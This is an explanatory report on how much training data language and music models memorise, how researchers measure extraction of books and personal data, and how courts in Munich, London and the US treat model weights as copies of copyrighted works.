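If p is the chance that one try produces the passage, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, that is about 37%, so the passage appears at least once about 63% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 300 tries.

Researchers can find p without running the tries, by feeding the model the full passage and reading off the probability it assigns to each correct token.

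*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given 50 tokens of the novel, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta produces the next 50 exactly with a probability of 14.3%, or about one try in seven. The model's most likely continuation differs slightly from the novel, so a test that checked only that continuation would have recorded a failure. The exact text and two close variants have a combined probability of about 36%.

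In the same study, the share of Wikipedia passages that researchers could extract from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when they also counted passages with small differences from the original.

### One book almost in full, most books hardly at all

Most earlier research reported averages across a training set, which give little information about any one author's book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured individual books instead. They tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights, using 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training.

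The researchers took the first 100 tokens of a book, used the first 50 as the prompt, and calculated the probability that the model would continue with the next 50. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated this until they reached the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 of these overlapping passages. They treated a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

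The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It gives the share of each book that falls within continuations that a model would generate with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
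| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B memorised almost all of one and almost none of the other, so a model does not necessarily memorise a book it was trained on. The three models also memorised very different amounts of *Harry Potter*, which suggests that a developer's choices affect how much a model memorises. For example, removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation.

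Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with less than 2% of each extractable from Llama 3.1 70B even at the 0.1% threshold. On average, the model had memorised only about 0.6% of sequences in Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about half of *The Alchemist*. The researchers picked half of the 200 books deliberately, including many popular titles, so the sample overstates how common heavily memorised books are in Books3.

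How much text can be extracted also depends on the length of the prompt. Researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low extraction rate can therefore mean that the prompts were too short, although for some books longer prompts made hardly any difference.

These tests recover a book in fragments, and whoever runs them needs the book to write the prompts. The researchers therefore also tried to generate *Harry Potter* in one continuous run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, using only its own earlier output as the prompt. At the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop, they inserted the next chapter number. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a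 perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting.

### How much the weights could hold

A model is far smaller than its training data, and developers often argue that it therefore cannot contain that data. Whether it could contain a particular book depends on how much information each parameter can store.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers added more strings, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that gives:

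70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits ≈ 31 GB

Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes of text per token, that is about 60 TB, so the weights could hold roughly 0.05% of that text. Morris and colleagues estimate that a training set of that many tokens takes up about 7 TB on disk, which would raise the share to around 0.45%. By either estimate, the model cannot have stored most of its training data.

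Yet 31 GB could hold more than 65,000 books the length of the first *Harry Potter* book, which has about 77,000 words, or 460,000 bytes at six bytes a word. The estimate therefore supports both the developer's claim that the model is not a compressed library of everything in its training data and an author's claim that it has ample room for one novel.

The estimate has a large margin of error. It comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model is at least 3,500 times as large. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on made-up facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), an experiment modelled on the one with random strings produced only about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, 70 billion parameters could still hold 7 GB, or about 15,000 novels. All these figures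 are the most a model could memorise, and a working model also needs capacity for grammar, facts and everything else it has learned.

### Comparing seen and unseen text

Running the same test on text the model cannot have seen shows how many apparent extractions are really predictions. The 2025 study of books included such controls. When the researchers tested Llama 3.1 on a novel published after its training ended, they extracted only the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on a collection of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. They recovered only widely copied quotations, for example from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

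Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) formalized this check in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, whose text the model had probably seen elsewhere.

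The researchers then compared older books with new ones by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* and its 2025 prequel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations from older works from the new books, including lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". In Llama 3.1 70B, no 50-token continuation in the remaining text had a probability above about 10^−21. A passage in an older book that has a higher probability than anything in its newer counterpart is probably memorised, even if that probability is minute.

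By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost nothing of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. These percentages are less certain than those for Wikipedia, because each is based on a single comparison book.

Much of this memorised text would never come out in practice. The researchers set a limit of 100,000 tries per passage and required a 95% chance of success. Under those conditions, they could extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% allowing small differences. A passage with a 10^−21 probability of being generated on each try would need about 3 × 10^21 tries, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second.

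### Email addresses and phone numbers

Personal data is harder to test because it is usually short. A phone number is far below the 50-token minimum, but a model is very unlikely to produce all the digits by chance. The test therefore must determine whether the model could have inferred the data from the prompt.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could complete 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public training set. The models were given up to 80 tokens of the text just before each item. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of the items exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses but less than 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7%.

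The study had no control using text absent from the training data, which matters especially for email addresses. If the prompt mentions Hannah Pryce, a model can guess an address made from her first name, surname and "gmail.com" without having seen it.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. They tested models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. The largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as the person's name or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. On prompts with fewer clues, the success rate fell almost to zero. With enough clues, the models could also complete addresses that were not in their training data.

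The two studies used different models and training sets, so the second does not refute the first, but it makes it likely that some of the 13.6% were correct guesses. A correct guess can still expose someone's address, but it doesn't show that the address was in the weights. Luo and colleagues tested only models' outputs, and did not study personal data that developers add in later rounds of training.

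Tests for exact wording can also miss personal data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes what a model learns about people as statistical associations, such as a link between a name, an attribute and a value. A model could connect "Hannah Pryce" with "stroke" without being able to reproduce a sentence of the essay. These associations are weak for people the training data rarely mentions, and the model may invent details about them instead. One essay is therefore unlikely to teach a model about Pryce's illness, but hundreds of news articles about a politician's illness probably would.

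### Does extraction prove that the model holds a copy?

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, accept that weights encode information about the training data but deny that a successful extraction shows the model to be a copy of that data. Their main objection is that the person running the test supplies part of the result. Researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting the model with other passages from the book, which requires already having it. The role of the prompt also matters in *GEMA v Suno*, a German case about AI-generated songs.

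Haviv and colleagues compare a model with other ways of storing data. Anyone can open a PDF or an MP3 with standard software that contains no information about the work inside. An encrypted PDF contains the same information even if nobody has the key, but they argue that in that case it is not a copy. They also mention experiments that reconstruct pictures from scans of a viewer's brain. Such a scan contains information about the picture, but the software fills in much of the result using information about other images, and few people would say that the brain contains a copy.

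Tests on unseen text partly answer the objection that the prompt supplies the content. If it did, a 50-token prompt from a new book would work about as well as one from an old book, but it doesn't. The difference can also be measured in bits. Encoding a passage with the model's help takes log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gives the passage. For Llama 3.1 70B, even the most predictable passage in the unseen books took about 70 bits, while a passage of *Harry Potter* with a probability of 50% takes one. The prompts were the same length, so the other 69 or so bits must have come from the weights.

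Morris and colleagues, who produced the 3.6-bit estimate, raised another challenge. They also trained models on ordinary web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had not seen. The researchers concluded that every successful extraction in that setting was due to the models' general ability to predict text. Cooper and colleagues reply that a negative result with one procedure is not evidence against positive results with another that uses proper controls. The findings are compatible, because popular books are duplicated in training data. Together they suggest that a text which appears only once in a very large training set is usually safe from extraction.

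The objection that the prompt supplied the recovered text is weakest for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B. A few opening words and some chapter numbers cannot have supplied a 304-page novel, and the standard software that ran the model contained none of the text, so in this respect the weights are more like an MP3 than a brain scan.

The argument against treating a passage as recoverable is much stronger when the model produces it at most once in a thousand tries, because someone without the book could not tell which of the thousand outputs was the real text. The least probable passages of *The Da Vinci Code* are an extreme case. The controls indicate that the weights contain information about them, but sampling would take longer than the age of the universe to produce them, which makes them more like an encrypted PDF.

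## Model weights as copies in European and British copyright law

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a trained model can be a copy of works in its training data. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, and in July 2026 the same chamber reached a similar conclusion about the music generator Suno. The claims in the two November cases were different, so the rulings are less contradictory than they look. The claimant in Munich had shown that the models output the songs, while Getty did not argue that the weights contained its pictures.

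### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the claimant in both Munich cases, is a collecting society that licenses music in Germany for composers, lyricists and publishers. It asked ChatGPT for lyrics by authors it represents and got them, either word for word or with small changes. The nine songs include the recent hit "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and a children's Christmas song by Rolf Zuckowski, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025).

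GEMA used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos". Unlike the researchers who tested models on books, it did not have to supply any of the text, so the wording of the answers cannot have come from the prompts.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store or copy particular texts, and that their parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. It also argued that users are responsible for the answers to their prompts.

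The court first compared ChatGPT's answers with the original lyrics. It concluded that the models must have memorised the songs, because they were too long and complex for the matches to be coincidence. GEMA did not have to obtain OpenAI's training data or show which parameters held which song.

The court then asked whether a memorised lyric is a reproduction under Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive. In passages translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it left open how memorisation works in detail. It considered it irrelevant whether the model is described as storing the lyrics or as having parameters that reflect what it has learned, because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model" either way. The form of the copy made no difference either, because Article 2 covers reproduction "in any form", which includes values that make certain words probable. People cannot read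 "Atemlos" in a file of weights, but they can perceive it through a chatbot, and under ECJ case law it is enough that a work can be perceived with technical aids.

The court also rejected OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and does not always give the same answer. The tests on *The Great Gatsby* showed that a model can have memorised a text and still vary its answers, and GEMA's mixture of exact and slightly altered lyrics fits that pattern.

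### Why the mining exception did not cover the lyrics

OpenAI's main alternative argument relied on the text and data mining (TDM) exception. The court accepted that the exception can apply to language models, but considered parts of the developer's work separately. The exception covers the copies a developer makes to assemble a training set, for example by converting web pages into machine-readable text. The developer may also extract information such as rules of syntax, common terms and relationships between meanings, and turn it into parameters.

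The court considered that memorising a whole lyric goes beyond extracting information. The author can no longer assume that the analysis won't affect the market for the song, because the finished model can supply the song. The court refused to widen the exception to promote innovation, saying that the "clear wording" of Article 4 prohibited this.

The wording of Article 4 supports the court. It lets a developer keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and a lyric in the weights of a commercial chatbot remains there after the analysis has ended. OpenAI's best answer is that the lyric is an unwanted by-product of lawful analysis, but it is not obvious why that should entitle a company to go on using the copy in a product.

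The court held that songwriters had not implicitly consented, because they had no reason to expect that anyone would train language models on their lyrics. It also held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's answers, because the company had chosen the training data, designed the models and operated them. Responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an infringing answer, but a request for a song's chorus does not count as provocation.

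The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, disclose how far it had used them and what it had earned, and pay damages. A breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment. The order applies to copies in the models as well as in the answers, so filtering the lyrics out of answers would not be enough to comply.

### Six melodies in Suno

Suno, an American company, offers a tool that turns a short text prompt into a finished song. GEMA sued it over six compositions: "Atemlos durch die Nacht" (also at issue in the OpenAI case), "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young", "Big in Japan" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". This time GEMA claimed only the music, not the lyrics. Conventus Law dates the judgment to 31 July 2026 and describes it as the first European decision on a generative music tool.

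Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings taken from YouTube, including the six songs. It had converted the audio into tokens, rounding the values and discarding fine detail. Everyone agreed that the finished model did not contain the recordings, but the parties disputed whether it contained the compositions.

GEMA gave Suno the lyrics, a musical style and the title of each song, but no information about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. It entered 338 prompts in all, repeating identical ones between 4 and 176 times. Some of the resulting tracks closely resembled the originals.

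Suno replied that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA had claimed only that the model contained six songs. If a model were trained on a million recordings, 1% would be 10,000, so it could hold far less than that and still contain the six. Research also links memorisation to how often a work occurs in the training data, and Suno itself had described this effect for popular songs.

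Suno also said that GEMA had provoked the results by entering complete lyrics. The court answered that lyrics leave much of the melody open. A stressed syllable has to fall on a stressed beat, but that does not determine whether the melody rises or falls. The words of "Amazing Grace", for example, also fit the tune of "The House of the Rising Sun", so if Suno returned the original melody, it must have come from the model.

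The court also did not regard repeating a prompt as steering the model. A user steers a model with suggestive prompts that push it towards a particular result, whereas entering the same prompt again changes neither the input nor the output probabilities. After ruling out both steering and chance, the court held that one matching output for each song was enough. It declined to commission an expert opinion because Suno had not engaged with the studies in evidence or offered another explanation for the matches.

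This part of the judgment is open to criticism because repeating a prompt, though it does not steer the model, gives more chances for a coincidental match. If a model that had never encountered a song had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a matching melody on each try, its chance of at least one match in 176 tries would be about 16%. At one in a million per try, it would be about 0.02%. The true chance is probably very small for a long melody, and matches for all six songs make coincidence less plausible. But an expert could have measured that chance by giving Suno the lyrics and titles of songs released after its training, much as Cooper and colleagues tested language models on new books.

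### A copy that leaves things out

In the OpenAI case, the court had said that the models incorporated the lyrics completely. It could not say the same of the recordings in *GEMA v Suno*, so it relaxed the test. Under the new test, a model memorises a work if its parameters incorporate at least part of the content itself and not only patterns. The test depends on which parts they incorporate rather than how much.

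The court compared the model with progressive JPEG and MP3 files. A progressive JPEG scatters the information about any part of the picture through the file. An MP3 permanently discards sound that listeners would hardly notice, yet nobody doubts that it is a copy of the song. Something can therefore be a copy even if its information is scattered or some detail is lost.

Suno objected that a reproduction needs a stable storage location that someone can address directly, regardless of context, with the same result each time. The court considered this condition met for anyone with full access to the parameters, and added that the reproduction right does not require repeatable playback. The weights of a finished model are stable. Its output varies mainly because the software makes random choices during generation, which an operator can usually switch off or repeat.

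The judges compared Suno's tracks with the songs note by note, from the standpoint of an average listener, to decide whether the tracks reproduced them. They followed the ECJ's ruling in *Mio*, under which a court looks for a work's protected details rather than a similar overall impression. They saw no need for an expert on this question either, because they considered themselves able to judge what an average listener would recognise.

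The court repeated that the TDM exception covers training in principle but not memorised works, and refused to extend it by analogy because authors receive no payment under it. It went further than it had in 2025 by adding that the exception does not cover training on protected works at all if current technology cannot prevent memorisation. Large language models generally memorise some of their training data, so applying this statement literally would leave little of the exception for their developers.

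Suno would have lost on this point anyway, because Article 4 requires lawful access. YouTube lets anyone listen to the six songs but uses a technical measure called the Rolling Cipher to prevent downloads, and Suno had circumvented it. The court also held that complying with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, cannot replace a copyright licence.

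The copies in the weights came under German law because Suno kept its model on servers in Germany. Moving the servers would not have avoided liability, since the court found a separate infringement in offering the model to the German public through a website. It reasoned that Suno thereby held the memorised songs ready for retrieval, even if nobody retrieved them. The court rejected the claim under the right of making available, which requires that users can call up a work at a time of their choosing, because a user might need 176 attempts to get a song. It relied instead on the broader right of communication to the public.

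The court applied US law to the training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence. It did not decide whether the weights are also copies under US law.

### What Getty argued in London

Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model trained partly on pictures from Getty's websites. Getty originally claimed that the training and some of the model's outputs infringed its copyright, but it dropped both claims at the end of the trial. It had found no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the UK, and UK copyright law covers only copying done there.

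The remaining claim was for secondary infringement. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company can be liable for importing or distributing an "infringing copy" that someone else made abroad. Section 27 extends the term to an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because Stability AI could not have made them without copying Getty's photographs during training. That copying would have infringed copyright if the company had done it in the UK. Getty did not argue that the weights stored the photographs.

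Suppose a cook abroad photocopies fifty cookbooks without permission, studies the copies, throws them away and writes down general rules for baking bread. On Getty's reading, the sheet of rules could be an infringing copy when it reaches the UK, even though it contains no sentence from any of the books, because making it involved illegal photocopying.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage. But she held that "an infringing copy must be a copy" (quoted by Taylor Wessing), so an article that has never contained a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy. She relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), a case about chips for PlayStation consoles, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data. In her view, Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's pictures, although training on those pictures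 had changed the weights.

The judge based this on the experts' account that such models learn statistical patterns instead of storing images. The experts pointed out that LAION-5B, the image collection used in training, takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights take up only 3.44 gigabytes. The weights are therefore too small to store all the images, but they could still store some, as with Suno's 1%. At 100 kilobytes each, about 34,000 photographs would fit in 3.44 gigabytes. The judge accepted that models can memorise, and mentioned watermarks, which appear on a great many training images. But she had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of the photographs in the case.

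The High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. She explained in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that the appeal had a real prospect of success because it raised a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers could disagree. No court had considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, and the answer could also affect other intangible articles such as software.

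At the same hearing she formally dismissed the claims that Getty had dropped. She wanted the order to record that Getty had abandoned them, so nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them. The case therefore does not establish that training a model on copyrighted pictures is lawful in the UK.

### How far the rulings conflict

| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *GEMA v Suno* | *Getty v Stability AI* |
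|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine lyrics | Six compositions, without lyrics | Photographs |
| Claim about the weights | They contain the lyrics | They contain the music | They are infringing copies because making them involved copying |
| Evidence of memorisation | Lyrics returned on simple requests | Matching music, after up to 176 identical prompts | None for any of the photographs |
| Ruling on the weights | They contain copies | They contain copies | They are not infringing copies |

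Taylor Wessing considers the approaches in *GEMA v OpenAI* and *Getty* comparable and attributes the different results to the evidence. This is largely right. Without evidence of memorised photographs, a German court would probably have dismissed a claim that the weights contained them. The London judgment in *Getty* does not prevent a model from being an infringing copy if it contains a copy.

The two courts disagree about what it means for a model to contain a copy. The London judge treated learning patterns and storing pictures as alternatives, and found that Stable Diffusion learned patterns. The Munich court thought the distinction did not matter, provided the work could be reproduced from the parameters. Because of Getty's concession, the London judge did not have to decide how English law treats a picture that a model has learned well enough to reproduce. The 1988 Act defines copying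 to include storing a work in any medium by electronic means, and a future claimant would have to show that encoding a work in weights counts as storing it.

Suppose the twelve-line poem about a frozen river at the end of the user's essay has circulated so widely that a chatbot recites it on request. Under the Munich approach, weights kept on a German server contain a copy of the poem. In London, the poet would have the evidence that Getty lacked, but whether the weights count as a copy would be an open legal question. If the chatbot's developer had trained it on the poem but it could not reproduce a line, the poet would have no claim over the weights in Munich, and in London would need an appeal court to accept Getty's reading of the statute.

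A win for Getty would therefore go further than the Munich rulings, because a model trained abroad on unlicensed works could be an infringing copy in the UK even if it had memorised none of them. The UK never adopted the EU's general exception for text and data mining. Its own exception, in section 29A of the 1988 Act, covers only non-commercial research, so a commercial developer would have few defences.

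### Objections to the Munich reasoning

Haviv and colleagues object that the person writing the prompt supplies part of the result. This objection is weak against *GEMA v OpenAI*, where the prompts contained none of the lyrics, but stronger against *GEMA v Suno*, where GEMA entered the complete words of each song. However, the words and title identified the song GEMA wanted without supplying its melody.

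Unlike a search index, the weights also hold no separate record of any one work, so a work is much harder to find and remove from a model. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, the blog post critical of the OpenAI ruling, counts search indexes among the places that hold real copies. But Article 2 does not require a copy to be easy to locate, and the Munich court had evidence that users could obtain the lyrics by asking for them.

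Cooper and Grimmelmann defend the underlying idea, though under US law. They say a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, and they regard such a model as a copy. They also reject the comparison between a model and a video recorder, which records anything its owner chooses. Training makes a model better at producing some outputs than others, which supports the Munich court's decision to hold the provider responsible rather than the user.

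Under their definition, a garbled melody that appears once in 176 tries would be a harder case than a lyric that ChatGPT returned almost word for word. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, also about US law, predicts that courts will find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. The OpenAI ruling would easily fit that approach. The Suno ruling might not, at least for the song that needed the most attempts.

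European scholars have also supported parts of the Munich position. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may involve reproduction under Article 2, and that offering the results through a public interface may trigger the right of communication to the public. Hacker (Verfassungsblog, 2025) treated the status of the finished model as separate from the legality of training.

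Lawyers often analyse the copying of works for training (the input) separately from what the model generates (the output). The Munich court made this separation harder to maintain by relying on outputs to prove an infringement inside the model. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) raised a related concern about *Like Company v Google*, the Hungarian case about a chatbot's summary of a news article, and objected to a line of questioning by Advocate General Szpunar at the hearing. Szpunar's opinion nevertheless deals with training and chatbot answers in separate parts.

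A court can use a model's outputs as evidence that its weights contain a copy without treating the outputs and the weights as the same thing, just as it can infer from a photocopy that an original existed. A provider that blocks every infringing answer may therefore still have a copy in its weights.

A further objection is that the rulings make the TDM exception useless, because no developer can promise that its model has memorised nothing. This exaggerates the effect of the first Munich ruling, which left developers free to compile training data and extract patterns from it, and made them liable only for works that a claimant could show to be in the model. Developers can also reduce the number of memorised works, for example by removing duplicates from the training data. The objection is much stronger against the statement in *GEMA v Suno* that unavoidable memorisation excludes training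 from the exception altogether. On that reading, six memorised songs could make it unlawful to train on millions of others that left no recoverable trace.

### What the Advocate General says about training

The Budapest court that referred *Like Company v Google* asked the European Court of Justice (ECJ) whether training a language model reproduces press articles and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception permits it. Advocate General Szpunar advised the ECJ not to answer. He reasoned that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers.

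Szpunar (2026) discusses training anyway in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional and that he may refine them in future cases.

Szpunar considers that training on protected works involves acts of reproduction, so a developer needs permission or an exception. In his view, the text and data mining (TDM) exception generally permits these acts. He also concludes that the *three-step test* does not require a narrower reading of the exception. Under this test, an exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder's interests.

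Cornelißen describes the limits Szpunar places on this freedom. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or circumvent technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. A robots.txt file is sufficient, as is Google-Extended, a setting that lets website owners keep their pages out of Gemini's training. A reservation in a website's terms of use may also count if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Rightholders can check whether developers have complied by consulting the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires.

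Suno would fail these conditions because it circumvented YouTube's protection against downloads. On this point, Szpunar and the Munich court agree.

Szpunar's opinion has a separate heading for "the trained model in itself", but neither the ECJ's press release nor Cornelißen's account reports whether he concluded that a trained model is itself a copy. He does not reject the Munich rulings by supporting the exception, because the Munich court also applies it to ordinary training and excludes only what the model memorises.

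His view is much harder to reconcile with the broader statement in *GEMA v Suno*. If training is generally lawful, it cannot all fall outside the exception just because large models memorise some works. An appeal court could drop that statement and keep the rest of the Suno judgment, since Suno's unlawful access to the recordings was enough to defeat its defence.

Google welcomed the opinion. According to AFP's *IA* (2026), a spokesperson said that Gemini learns patterns to produce original content, not to reproduce existing works. That may be true of nearly everything a model generates, but a court could still find that its weights contain nine lyrics.

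### The appeals

None of the three rulings came from an appeal court. OpenAI decided to appeal against the first Munich judgment, and in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, MLex expected the case to depend on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. The judgment against Suno was not final when Conventus Law described it. The firm thought an appeal was likely and would mainly target the 176 prompts, the standard for memorisation and the ruling on training in the United States. In London, Getty has the judge's permission to argue all its grounds before the Court of Appeal.

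The Munich court saw no need to refer either case to the ECJ. In *GEMA v OpenAI* it considered EU law clear enough and noted that the ECJ would interpret the same rules in *Like Company*. The ECJ may not do so, because if the judges follow Szpunar they will decline to answer the questions about training. A higher German court could then refer the question of memorised works itself. AFP expected the ECJ's judgment within about six months of the opinion, so by May 2027.

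Germany's Federal Court of Justice is also hearing a photographer's case against LAION, the organisation behind the image collection used for Stable Diffusion. The case concerns whether the TDM exception covers copying a photograph to compile a dataset. The Munich court already regards such copying as covered, so a ruling for LAION would not settle the status of lyrics and melodies in a model's weights.

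## Model weights as copies in United States copyright law

No US court is known to have decided whether a trained model is a copy of works in its training data. Judges have mostly dealt with two related issues. They have rejected the claim that every model is a derivative work of all its training data, and they have ruled on whether developers may copy works to build a model, even if the finished model reproduces none of them. The claim that a model contains copies of particular works succeeded in Munich. In California, it has survived a motion to dismiss but has not been decided.

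### What section 101 leaves open

In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of the song it played, because people could not read the music in its holes. Congress abandoned that rule in the Copyright Act of 1976, and section 101 of the Act covers copies that people can perceive only "with the aid of a machine or device". According to the congressional report on the Act, the work could take the form of "words, numbers, notes, sounds, pictures" or other symbols.

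Weights are numbers stored on a disk for years, so neither their format nor the duration requirement from *Cablevision* excludes them. However, a copy must itself supply the work. A piano can play the same song as a piano roll, but nobody would call the piano a copy of the song, because the pianist supplies the notes. A language model resembles a piano in that it can produce almost any text, but it also resembles a roll if it has memorised a lyric, because it may return the lyric on a simple request.

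A piano roll plays the same song every time, whereas the Llama model tested on *The Great Gatsby* reproduced one passage exactly in about one of every seven tries. Section 101 does not specify how reliably an object must reproduce a work to count as a copy of it.

Older cases about changeable works give little help with model weights. In *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982), each player's moves changed an arcade game's display, but the Second Circuit held that the display was fixed in the machine's memory chips because many of the sights and sounds stayed the same. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit refused copyright protection to a wildflower garden, partly because living plants constantly change. Neither case involved an object that yields a work on some attempts but not others, as a model can.

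The law professor Mark Lemley and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper examine this problem in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. They find the statute and case law "largely unhelpful" because nobody has ever had to decide under copyright law whether information that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it. Lemley used to represent defendants in several AI cases, including three discussed below, but had no clients as of July 2026.

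### Is every model a derivative work?

The broadest claim is that a model is a derivative work of every work in its training data, regardless of what it has memorised. Its supporters argue that the model is "based upon" each of those works because the developer could not have made it without the training data. Rightholders had good reason to try this argument because they would not have to extract anything from the model, and US law does not require a derivative work to be fixed.

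The claim that a model is itself an infringing derivative work failed in two early cases. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion in January 2023. According to Lemley and Cooper, Judge William Orrick rejected the claim in October 2023. In November 2023, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the same claim in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. He called it "nonsensical" because no one could understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of their books.

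The congressional report supports these rulings. It states that an infringing derivative work must "incorporate a portion of the copyrighted work in some form", and that a detailed commentary on a book, or music inspired by a novel, would not normally infringe. This is so even though the commentator could not have written the commentary without the book. If dependence alone were enough, anyone with a single blog post among a model's trillions of training tokens could claim rights over the whole model.

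In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California judge rejected a related claim by authors that everything ChatGPT wrote was a derivative work of their books. Under that claim, even output unrelated to the books, such as a recipe, would infringe their copyrights.

These decisions do not protect a model that has memorised a work. The U.S. Copyright Office said in its 2025 report on AI training that weights may infringe both the reproduction and derivative work rights, but only if the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work.

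### "Compressed copies" in Stable Diffusion

The artists also claimed that Stable Diffusion contained copies of their pictures. Judge Orrick was at first unsure what they meant, and according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, he wanted them to give plausible facts about how the model contained "compressed copies" of training images. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023) reports that he still let Andersen's direct infringement claim against Stability AI proceed. He accepted the results of a search for her name on haveibeentrained.com, a website that shows which images appear in AI training sets, as evidence that the company had used her work.

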